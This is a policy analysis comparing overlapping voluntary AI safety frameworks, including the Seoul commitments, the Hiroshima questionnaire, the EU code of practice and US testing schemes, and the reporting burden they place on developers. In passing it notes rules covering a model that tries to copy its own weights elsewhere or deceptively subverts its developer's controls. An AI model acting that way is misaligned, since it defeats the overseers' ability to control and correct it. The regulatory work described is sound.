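# Overlapping voluntary AI safety frameworks: the burden on developers, the quality of their reports, and proposals for harmonisation

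## The voluntary frameworks and how they came to overlap

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of commitments, questions or practices that a company chooses to adopt or answer and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Governments, summits and standards bodies have produced about ten of them since the start of 2023. Most are written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (laws often identify them by the computation used in training). A few also cover deployers, organisations that put an AI system into use whether or not they built it. The frameworks cover much of the same information: which severe risks a company looks for, how it tests for them, and what it does when a test goes badly. They differ in their wording, timing and intended readers.

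Complaints about this came up at the AI summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish company Silo AI, by then part of the chipmaker AMD, granted that voluntary commitments might help bridge the gap between practice and legislation, but called them "yet another complexity that practitioners eventually need to spend time with", as Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*. Sara Hooker, vice president of research at Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the companies' answers. She said Cohere had written about privacy, security and multilingual effects, while others had written about more distant risks. Lisa Soder of the policy organisation Interface found the published answers full of phrases like "we may decide", and wanted the commitments to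 have a basis in legislation.

These three complaints are distinct. Sarlin's is about the developer's time, but it included no estimate of hours or money. Hooker's is about comparability, meaning whether a reader can tell from two companies' answers how their practices differ. Hooker did credit the G7 questionnaire, a newer scheme that had opened a few days earlier, with standardising some of the questions. Soder's would apply even if only one framework existed, since a company can hedge in one document as easily as in eight.

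### The frameworks in order of appearance

Neither of the two most general frameworks calls for a public report. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It sorts the work under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage) and lets the organisation decide what to document. Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike with the NIST framework, an outside auditor can certify a company against it. The auditor assesses the company's management system by checking whether it has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance, so a customer learns little from the certificate about whether a particular model is dangerous.

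The pledges began in July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained safety commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release and to publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do. They said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

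In October 2023 the G7 governments issued their International Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems (the Hiroshima code), which has 11 actions. At first there was no way to tell whether a company followed it, so in 2024, during Italy's G7 presidency, the member governments asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find one. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a questionnaire based on the 11 actions, with answers that anyone can read online. The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had agreed in advance to file by 15 April. The first round produced 25 reports. A second version, from May 2026, is open to deployers and other providers as well as developers.

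On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Seoul commitments. The commitments set three outcomes: companies should manage severe risks, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it (AGORA policy database, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The main document they call for is a safety framework, in which a company states which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. According to the UK government's announcement, the signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the Paris summit, bringing the number to 20 (MLex, 2025).

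Several companies had been publishing safety frameworks since September 2023, before the Seoul summit made the practice a commitment. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. All twelve are Seoul signatories, so by that count eight of the twenty signatories had no published policy ten months after the Paris summit, when the policies were due. The twelve policies also differ in scope, which supports Hooker's remark about reconciling answers. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

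Testing agreements differ in that the company hands over a model instead of a document. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without them.

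The EU code of practice gives providers of general-purpose AI models a ready-made way to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the day after the European Commission confirmed the code, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of the most advanced models and requires them to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a model report, which describes one model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Providers may instead demonstrate compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

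The code's signatories have changed over time. Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission now lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Accexible was on the Commission's list in April 2026 but is no longer on it. Meta declined to sign from the start.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 added commitments of a different sort. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI as endorsing two of them. The companies agreed to help measure how people use AI in the economy, so that governments can make policy on jobs and other matters, and to evaluate models across languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment has much to do with the severe risks that the Seoul summit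 focused on, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) classes both under safety. They add to what companies have to answer for more than they duplicate earlier commitments.

The US government then added two schemes within four months. In April 2026, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the administration's brief interest in pre-release model reviews to that episode. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides only for voluntary government access to "covered frontier models". It told officials to devise the access scheme and a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities,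 which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to designate those models. The access lasts up to 30 days. News reports usually count those days back from public release, but the order counts them back from when the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may be earlier. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Officials finished the scheme in early August and briefed companies on it at the White House, which then declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. What outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing. They told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the scheme appears to leave out open-weight models (those whose trained parameters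 anyone can download) and that it does not clearly define its key terms.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors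 to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Side by side, as of early December 2026, the schemes that bear on safety look like this:

| Framework | Who asks | Whom it addresses | What document results | Who reads it | When it is due | What follows silence or breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | US standards agency | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Internal records, in any form | The organisation itself | No date | Nothing |
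| White House commitments (July 2023) | Biden administration | Seven companies at first, later more | Public report on each significant new model | Public | At release | No penalty |
| Hiroshima code and reporting framework (October 2023; February 2025) | G7, through the OECD | Developers, and since 2026 also deployers and other providers | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Public | In rounds; first filings by 15 April 2025 | No report appears online; no penalty |
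| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | Standards bodies; in practice, customers | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Management records and, for those who want it, a certificate | Auditor, customers | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | No certificate, or loss of it |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | UK and South Korea | 20 companies | Safety framework | Public | By the Paris summit of February 2025, then updates | No penalty |
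| CAISI testing agreements (August 2024; May 2026) | US Department of Commerce | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Test results, after the company gives access to a model | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Before release, sometimes after | No public penalty |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models | Model documentation and copyright policy; for the most advanced models, a safety framework and model report | Mainly the AI Office | Around each release, with updates | A company that stays out must show compliance another way; breach of the AI Act can bring fines |
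| Pre-release access scheme (June 2026) | White House, NSA and other agencies | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Government assessment, after the company gives access | Government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord (September 2026) | White House task force | Six companies | Roadmap for controls; auditor's report | The company's board | First steps by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No penalty, and no duty to publish the audit |

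A few companies have joined nearly all of these frameworks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each joined eight in a little over three years: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima reporting round, the CAISI agreements, the EU code, the New Delhi commitments, the June scheme and the accord. Microsoft joined all but the accord. Its chief executive attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Cohere, a much smaller company, has joined at least four. The number of signatures is a poor measure of work, though, because a company that has written a safety framework for Seoul can presumably reuse a good part of it for the AI Office in Brussels.

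### What "voluntary" means in each case

The word covers quite different situations, and much of the argument about burden turns on which of them people have in mind.

The 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord are all pledges, meaning promises about conduct that the company itself interprets. Signing is easy, and falling short so far seems to have little consequence, since the eight Seoul signatories missing from METR's count have faced no formal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Companies keep their pledges mainly because researchers, customers and the press can criticise them, and these critics need published information. The accord gives them less of it than the Seoul commitments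 did, because the auditors report to the board and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* found no requirement to publish the audit findings.

In a public questionnaire, such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a company describes its current practices under headings it did not choose, without making promises about the future. Readers can compare its answers with those of its rivals, which is supposed to push companies to answer fully. Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, welcomed the common format for this reason in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). However, a company can avoid the comparison by not filing.

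A code that helps companies show compliance with a law is voluntary in a narrower sense. Meta could refuse to sign the EU code, but it remained subject to the AI Act and would have to show compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which is an overstatement, since Meta stayed out and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. Still, it would be hard to call signing the EU code as optional as signing the accord.

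The American testing schemes fit none of these descriptions well. As with a pledge, a company can decline to take part, but one that does lets government staff examine its model, so its own account of its practices matters less. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the June order voluntary in form, but its full title includes the phrase "mandatory implications". Customers could make participation mandatory in practice. Some smaller developers told Nolan they feared that buyers would come to prefer "government-approved" models, in which case companies that stayed out would lose sales. The scheme is unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge how likely that is.

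According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law. California and New York are among them, and both states built their laws around the published safety frameworks that developers had promised at Seoul.

### Why the frameworks accumulate

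The frameworks overlap partly because each host that convenes the companies wants a result under its own name. The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on the results of its own Bletchley Park summit six months earlier, with more signatories. By 2026 the hosts' interests had shifted. The New Delhi summit moved the agenda from safety towards adoption and development, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) observed, and the Indian government secured commitments on usage data and languages. It could have asked the same companies to report their progress on the Seoul commitments, but that would have been a success for another host's summit, on a subject India had not chosen.

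Voluntary frameworks also overlap within a single government. In May 2026 CAISI described itself as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later the June order assigned the design of a second pre-release scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, with NIST, CAISI's parent, in a consulting role. In October Trump appointed the director of national intelligence to head a new task force, which is now responsible for the accord. A developer therefore has three overlapping voluntary discussions with the US government about the safety of the same model.

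Nobody gains from ending a framework, by contrast, and no sponsor appears to have formally withdrawn any of those described here. An executive order binds agencies until a president cancels it, so Trump had to revoke Biden's order on AI to end it, which he did in January 2025. The 2023 company commitments needed no such step. By their own terms they last until regulation replaces them, and Congress has passed none, so they still stand, although the administration that collected them is gone and nobody in government seems to be checking compliance. The Seoul commitments are in better shape because METR and others still use them as a yardstick, but the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated in February 2025. Unlike the other sponsors, CAISI reopened its 2024 agreements and replaced their terms, which it could do because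 each was a contract-like arrangement with a single company.

Companies also helped to create this overlap, a point the complaint in Paris left out. CSIS judges that the Seoul text probably came out of weeks of negotiation with the firms that signed it, and the text is among the lightest of the nine state bills, codes and proposals that CSIS compared. Leading developers advised the OECD on the Hiroshima questionnaire. The accord seems to have begun with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who started thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). A company may prefer a new pledge that the industry helps to draft to a law it does not control, even if the pledge means one more document to produce. So developers, or at least the largest ones, have accepted some of the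 overlap. Smaller firms such as Cohere and Silo AI had less say in the drafting and have fewer people to write the responses.

Most proposals for reducing the duplication keep the existing frameworks and try to connect them. A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement of one framework to the nearest requirement of another, so that a company can use the same answer for both. Mutual recognition goes further, because the body behind one framework accepts compliance with another as compliance with all or part of its own. In April 2025, Business at OECD was already asking for rules that work together across borders. Meanwhile, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish their own standards. The accord's one-page text does not tie those standards to the Seoul, Hiroshima or Brussels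 frameworks.

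## What the frameworks ask for, compared item by item

The more closely the frameworks' requests match, the more of them a developer can satisfy with one answer. The Hiroshima questionnaire, the Seoul commitments, and the safety and security chapter of the EU code account for most of the written material about severe risks. These three differ in form as well as content. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, contains 39 questions in seven sections, and a company can answer "no" to many of them without breaking any promise. The Seoul text consists of eight numbered promises and a paragraph of good practices. The EU chapter is by far the longest. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues set out ten commitments and the measures a signatory must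 carry out under each.

In the table below, "same" means that all three texts call for the same activity, even if the EU code sets a higher standard for it. "Partly the same" means that all three cover the same subject, but at least one makes the activity optional or defines it differently. The Hiroshima column covers the 2025 version.

| Item | Hiroshima questionnaire | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | Match |
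|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Whatever the company classifies as risk, "such as unreasonable risks" | "Severe risks", with no list | "Systemic risks", four of them compulsory | Partly the same |
| Risk thresholds | No question | Points at which risks "would be deemed intolerable" | "Systemic risk tiers" that "are measurable" | Seoul and EU only |
| Testing | "How your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" | Assessment "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying" | "At least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Same |
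| Outside evaluation | Whether the company uses "external independent expertise" | "How, if at all, external actors" take part | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Partly the same |
| Security of model weights | "Limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | A "Security Goal" that names the attackers | Same |
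| Incident reporting | Whether and how the company shares information about incidents | "Work toward information sharing" | Reports of "serious incidents" to the AI Office | Partly the same |
| Governance | How the company has "embedded" risk management | "Assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | "Defining clear responsibilities" at all levels | Same |
| Content provenance | "Labeling or watermarking mechanisms" | Ways to tell "if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | Nothing | Hiroshima and Seoul only |
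| Publication | All answers appear online | "Public transparency", with exceptions | Full documents to the AI Office, public summaries "as necessary" | Partly the same |
| Privacy and bias in training data | Separate questions on each | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Hiroshima only |
| Forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier | No question | Nothing | Estimated dates or probabilities, with reasons | EU only |

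The frameworks match most closely on securing model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The OECD and Seoul texts both use the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so a company could presumably use one paragraph for both. For the EU code, it would have to add which attackers it is defending against. According to METR's summary of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026, these must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere. Unlike the other two, the EU code exempts a model from this protection if a more capable one is free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

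All three texts assume that a developer tests a model before release. Under the EU code, a signatory also has to look for unexpected behaviour with open-ended tests and estimate how likely and how severe any resulting harm would be. It also runs lighter tests during development, at points it sets in advance. A description of testing that would be enough for the OECD would leave most of the AI Office's questions unanswered. Descriptions of governance are easier to reuse. The EU commitment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, covers responsibilities, resources and a "healthy risk culture". A company that has explained in the Hiroshima questionnaire who makes which decisions has already done a good part of that.

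The frameworks differ more on outside evaluation than they appear to. A company can answer no to the OECD's question about it in the Hiroshima reporting framework. Seoul signatories endorse external red-teaming (attempts by outsiders to make a model misbehave) as good practice, but their numbered commitment on outsiders only requires them to explain what role outsiders play, if any. Under the EU code, as METR reads it, a developer should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for its most capable ones. According to CSIS, a company can skip the outside evaluation if the model resembles one already known to be safe or if it cannot find adequate experts. Even with these exceptions, a company that brought in outsiders for a single brief exercise could satisfy the Hiroshima and Seoul frameworks but fall well short of the EU code.

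The 2025 questionnaire had no question about thresholds, although the largest companies that answered it had promised at Seoul to set them. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the version of May 2026, added a sentence on thresholds that is close to the Seoul wording, keeping "unless adequately mitigated" but replacing "intolerable" with "unreasonable". Under a footnote, companies may base thresholds on what a model can do, as at Seoul, or on how bad the harm would be, and a company that has no formal thresholds may describe how it makes decisions instead. The EU code is stricter. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define tiers by the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and must leave a safety margin for errors in its own tests. A Seoul or EU signatory has also agreed to hold the model back if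 it cannot bring a risk below its own limit, whereas a company answering the questionnaire has only described a policy.

Among the table items that all three texts touch on, incident reporting is the weakest match. The OECD asks several questions about it, including whether the company reports incidents publicly. The Seoul text contains no promise to report incidents to anyone. An EU signatory must notify the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

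The frameworks differ in what they make public by default. Hiroshima reports are published in full. Seoul signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but under the UK government's text they share the fuller version with trusted parties such as their home governments. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted safety framework within five business days of its confirmation, and the public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

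About a dozen of the 39 Hiroshima questions have no counterpart in the EU safety chapter, so a company cannot answer them by reusing what it writes for the AI Office about severe risks. They cover topics such as privacy, biased data, digital literacy, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and copyright, which has its own chapter in the EU code. An EU signatory also has to tell the AI Office how it intends to develop a model further over the next six months, which neither the OECD nor the Seoul text requires.

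Some of the repetition is within the questionnaire. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for companies preparing Hiroshima reports, pointed out that several items ask for similar information in different sections. Questions in three separate sections list vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse together, and two more questions deal with technical standards. The OECD's revision still has separate questions on standards in two sections, each with boxes for NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC standards. Connecting the questionnaire to other frameworks would not reduce this kind of duplication.

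### Agreement on procedure, disagreement on scope

Broader comparisons show a similar pattern. CSIS examined nine texts: the Seoul commitments, the EU safety chapter, a proposal by Anthropic, and six US state bills, three of which are now law. Four obligations appear in all nine: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce those risks. Most also require security measures and whistleblower protection, although Anthropic's proposal omits security measures and the Seoul commitments omit whistleblower protection.

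This agreement is somewhat looser than it sounds. "Publish" must be read very broadly to cover both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, because under the code a summary may be enough and is not always required. The nine texts are also not independent. CSIS attributes much of the convergence to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in one drafting process after another. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's failed bill SB 1047 before he chaired one of the EU code's working groups, and state legislators copied each other's less controversial versions. CSIS did not include the Hiroshima questionnaire, which would have fitted less well because no question in it calls for a safety framework by name.

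The nine texts differ on who has duties, for which models, over which risks, and at what level of harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. Illinois also puts duties on the outside auditors that developers must hire, and SB 1047 would have covered companies that rent out computing power. California's main obligations apply to a developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and earns over $500 million a year. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, has no revenue test, and lets the AI Office designate smaller models.

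It is hard to say which companies fall on each side of these thresholds. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. It concluded that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. METR's list of developers covered by the state laws and the EU's AI Act also includes Google and Anthropic. METR's list seems more plausible, because public estimates can easily miss a model whose developer has not disclosed how much computation went into it.

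The frameworks overlap most on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks, which every current state bill and the EU code cover in some form. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation. California's law has no such category, but it includes crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The frameworks differ more on the level of harm. A risk counts as catastrophic in California if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU's list of serious incidents includes the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. A company that has assessed a model under either set of rules therefore still has work to do to meet the other.

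An earlier comparison, Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024), examined documentation rules in eight frameworks, including the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. The most common documents were technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports. Most of the frameworks gave little detail about each document's contents or form. If the contents had been agreed, a company could have written one document and submitted it widely. Partnership on AI therefore urged the G7 to fill in the details of the Hiroshima code in step with the EU code.

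Partnership on AI's complaint about missing detail now applies much less to the EU code, which specifies the contents of a model report down to the number of sample outputs. The Hiroshima questionnaire gave companies common headings but no fixed format. Its 2026 version makes only limited reference to the EU code. A company can tick a box to say that it uses the code, or name it as a source for its own definitions of risk. The two sets of documents have probably become less alike as a result.

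Companies can respond to the same framework in very different ways. METR identified nine common elements in the twelve safety policies that Seoul signatories had published, and counted how many policies contained each. All twelve had measures to prevent misuse of a released model, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, although these are central to the Seoul text, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, because less thorough testing can make a dangerous model look harmless.

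METR placed passages from the EU code and California's law beside the corresponding wording in the companies' own policies, and the headings match fairly well. A company with a thorough policy could probably adapt it to meet the Seoul commitments, the EU code and California's law. But a company may believe it has met the Seoul commitments with a document that omits something the AI Office will want. For example, manipulation is one of the EU code's four compulsory risks, but only Google DeepMind and Nvidia, of the twelve companies with policies, listed it among the risks they covered in December 2025.

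### Why similar questions need different answers

Adapting a report from one framework to another takes more work than moving paragraphs under new headings, because the frameworks differ in what a report is about, who reads it, and what their shared terms mean.

A report can cover a company, a model or a service. A safety framework under the Seoul commitments describes a company's policy for all its frontier models. An EU model report describes one model, or several if the company cannot explain them separately. Companies answering the Hiroshima questionnaire can choose what to report on. Ema and colleagues advise companies to state at the start which of the three they are covering, and accept reports that cover more than one.

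Whether a report covers a model or a product matters because safeguards are often outside the model. A developer may offer the same model through its own chatbot, which filters dangerous requests, and to business customers who run it with different filters or none. The claim "We block requests for help with weapons" could be true of the chatbot but false of the model. The EU code covers models, not systems, although signatories must consider the software around a model when they assess risk. In one question of the revised Hiroshima questionnaire, by contrast, companies tick the kinds of information they publish "for any of your AI products". A company with ten products can therefore tick the box for test results if it publishes them for only one, and nobody could use that answer to write a report on each model. In a contribution to the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Microsoft's staff proposed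 separate modules for developers of models, developers of applications, and deployers. The 2026 version of the questionnaire does mark which roles each question is meant for, but respondents still decide whether their answers cover a model, a product or the whole company.

The reports' readers differ just as much. The handbook lists policymakers, users, investors, business customers, researchers and journalists as possible readers of a Hiroshima report. A business customer might start with the report when checking a supplier, then ask for details the supplier would never post online. The AI Office is a regulator bound by confidentiality rules, so a company can show it the exact tasks in a test of weapons knowledge, but publishing them could help someone build the weapon. A company therefore has to decide, passage by passage, what each reader may see, and people who understand both the science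 and the legal exposure need to approve those decisions.

The frameworks use some of the same words differently, and "risk" causes the most trouble. A company could truthfully write "we found no significant risk" in its Hiroshima, California and EU reports and mean something different each time. In the Hiroshima questionnaire, each company supplies its own definition, which can include copyright claims and biased hiring tools. California's definition starts at 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under the EU code, signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of a risk, at least in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

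Thresholds have the same problem, because the Seoul text allows companies to define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Most companies chose capabilities. According to METR, xAI instead based its threshold for biology and chemistry on safeguards, requiring the released system to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens could pass if it refused to share that knowledge. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the same model might have crossed a threshold, which would have required the company to strengthen the protection of its weights as well.

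The frameworks also define "safety" and "incident" differently. Cohere's policy extends "safety" to discriminatory outputs. In the EU code, safety measures change how a model behaves or who can use it, and security measures stop people from stealing it. California requires developers, under certain conditions, to report a model that deceptively subverts their controls. The EU's incident categories are based on the harm done, so it is less clear that a deception that harms no one belongs in any of them. A violation of someone's fundamental rights would be reportable in the EU, but usually not in California. A company that keeps one incident log for both has to record enough about each event to apply both definitions.

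### One biological test under each framework

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Four weeks before it plans to release a model, a developer recruits 100 people with undergraduate training in biology. Half use the model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only a web search. Both groups answer the same questions about planning how to produce a known pathogen. Experts judge 30% of the model group's answers to be correct, compared with 20% of the web-search group's.

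In the 2025 Hiroshima questionnaire, the developer describes its testing method, explains how test results lead to action, and states whether its public documents contain "details and results" of evaluations, but it doesn't have to give the figures. In the 2026 version, it ticks boxes for capability thresholds and for publishing summaries of test results, and adds a link to wherever the results appear. Readers can find the figures there if the linked page includes them. The ticked boxes would be the same whether the two groups had scored 21% and 20% or 90% and 20%. Companies update these reports about once a year, so the entry might appear long after the release.

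Under the Seoul commitments, the developer has to compare the result with its own threshold and see how close the model has come. What it can conclude depends on whose threshold it is, as the policies that METR collected in December 2025 show:

- Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The developer would have to judge whether ten percentage points on planning questions amount to significant help.
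- OpenAI compared the help with that from tools available in 2021. A web search today may return answers written by AI, so the control group in this experiment had better tools than OpenAI's definition allows, and the result may understate the model's effect.
- Google DeepMind looked for additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. The developer would need the same correction to the control group and, on top of that, an estimate of how much harm the extra correct answers could lead to.
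- xAI's test would need a different experiment altogether, because its threshold concerned refusals and the volunteers used a model with its safeguards off.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it promised, or holds the model back if they are not enough. The developer should tell the public how it assessed the model, but it can withhold the test questions, and perhaps the scores, on the ground that publishing them would increase risk. It would then share the details with its home government as appropriate.

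The EU code requires far more writing. In the model report, the developer gives the AI Office the scores, the tasks, the grading method, and a description of how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. It attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also compares the risk with safeguards on and off, names the risk tier the model has reached, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it cannot justify that, it must not put the model on the market, and after adding safeguards it must repeat the assessment. Unless an exception applies, independent evaluators should also examine the model. The code recommends giving them at least twenty business days (four weeks) before release. In this example, they would have to start when the developer recruits its volunteers, before there are any results to show the evaluators.

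Under NIST's guide and ISO/IEC 42001, the developer would keep the result in its own records. CAISI would run its own tests. Under California's law, the developer would publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results when it released the model.

The developer runs the experiment, which takes the most scientific work, only once, but the order in which it writes the reports affects how much it can reuse. From a complete EU report it can extract the comparison with its threshold, a public summary and the Hiroshima answers for the OECD, although it still has to check that each suits a different reader and definition. A developer that starts from the Hiroshima answers has almost nothing to build on. The EU code lets a signatory refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, but only if it has already given them to the AI Office.

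## How a company prepares its reports and what the work costs

How much work a framework creates depends on who in the company knows the answers and how many people have to agree on the wording. The Hiroshima questionnaire is the best-documented case. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and two colleagues interviewed people who had filled it in during the first round, then wrote a handbook for companies. Several of the companies have also described their work publicly. These accounts make it fairly clear who does what, but much less clear how long it takes.

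### From questionnaire to published report

The handbook by Ema and colleagues divides the work into six steps: setting up a team, collecting documents and fixing the report's scope, planning meetings, reaching agreement and getting approval, submitting the report, and updating it every year. It assumes the company has already reached the fourth or fifth of seven phases in building its AI governance. A company with no AI policy would have to write one first, and people can easily mistake that cost for the cost of reporting.

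The team can be a single coordinator, who has to understand the technical, legal and ethical questions well enough to know which department should answer them. In a Japanese company, the coordinator also has to check the English translation. At KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, Koichi Takagi did the job alone. Fujitsu's coordinator, Momoko Hosono, works in external affairs. According to the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2025), a report on an event at which eight participating companies spoke, Hosono liaised between the research divisions, the departments for ethics, quality and security, and the overseas offices. These departments had different priorities, so part of the job was to help them understand each other.

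The coordinator then gathers what the company has already written, such as guidelines for staff who use AI, risk policies, sustainability reports and technical blog posts. In a contribution to the handbook, Microsoft's staff list three existing documents they could draw on: the Frontier Governance Framework (the company's safety framework under the Seoul commitments), its internal standard for responsible AI and its Responsible AI Transparency Report. So at least one large developer reused material from one framework for another. But the staff also describe repeated drafting, close coordination between legal, technical and policy teams, and a rigorous review across those teams. The existing documents probably saved them a good deal of research but much less writing and checking.

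Before anyone drafts an answer, the company should decide who the report is for, what it will cover, and in which role the company is answering. A company that trains its own models and also sells services built on them has to choose between those roles, and the choice determines who does the work. For example, a question about testing goes to the people who trained the model if the company answers as a developer, and to the product team if it answers as a service provider. Under the handbook, the company can answer "not applicable" to a question that doesn't fit its role.

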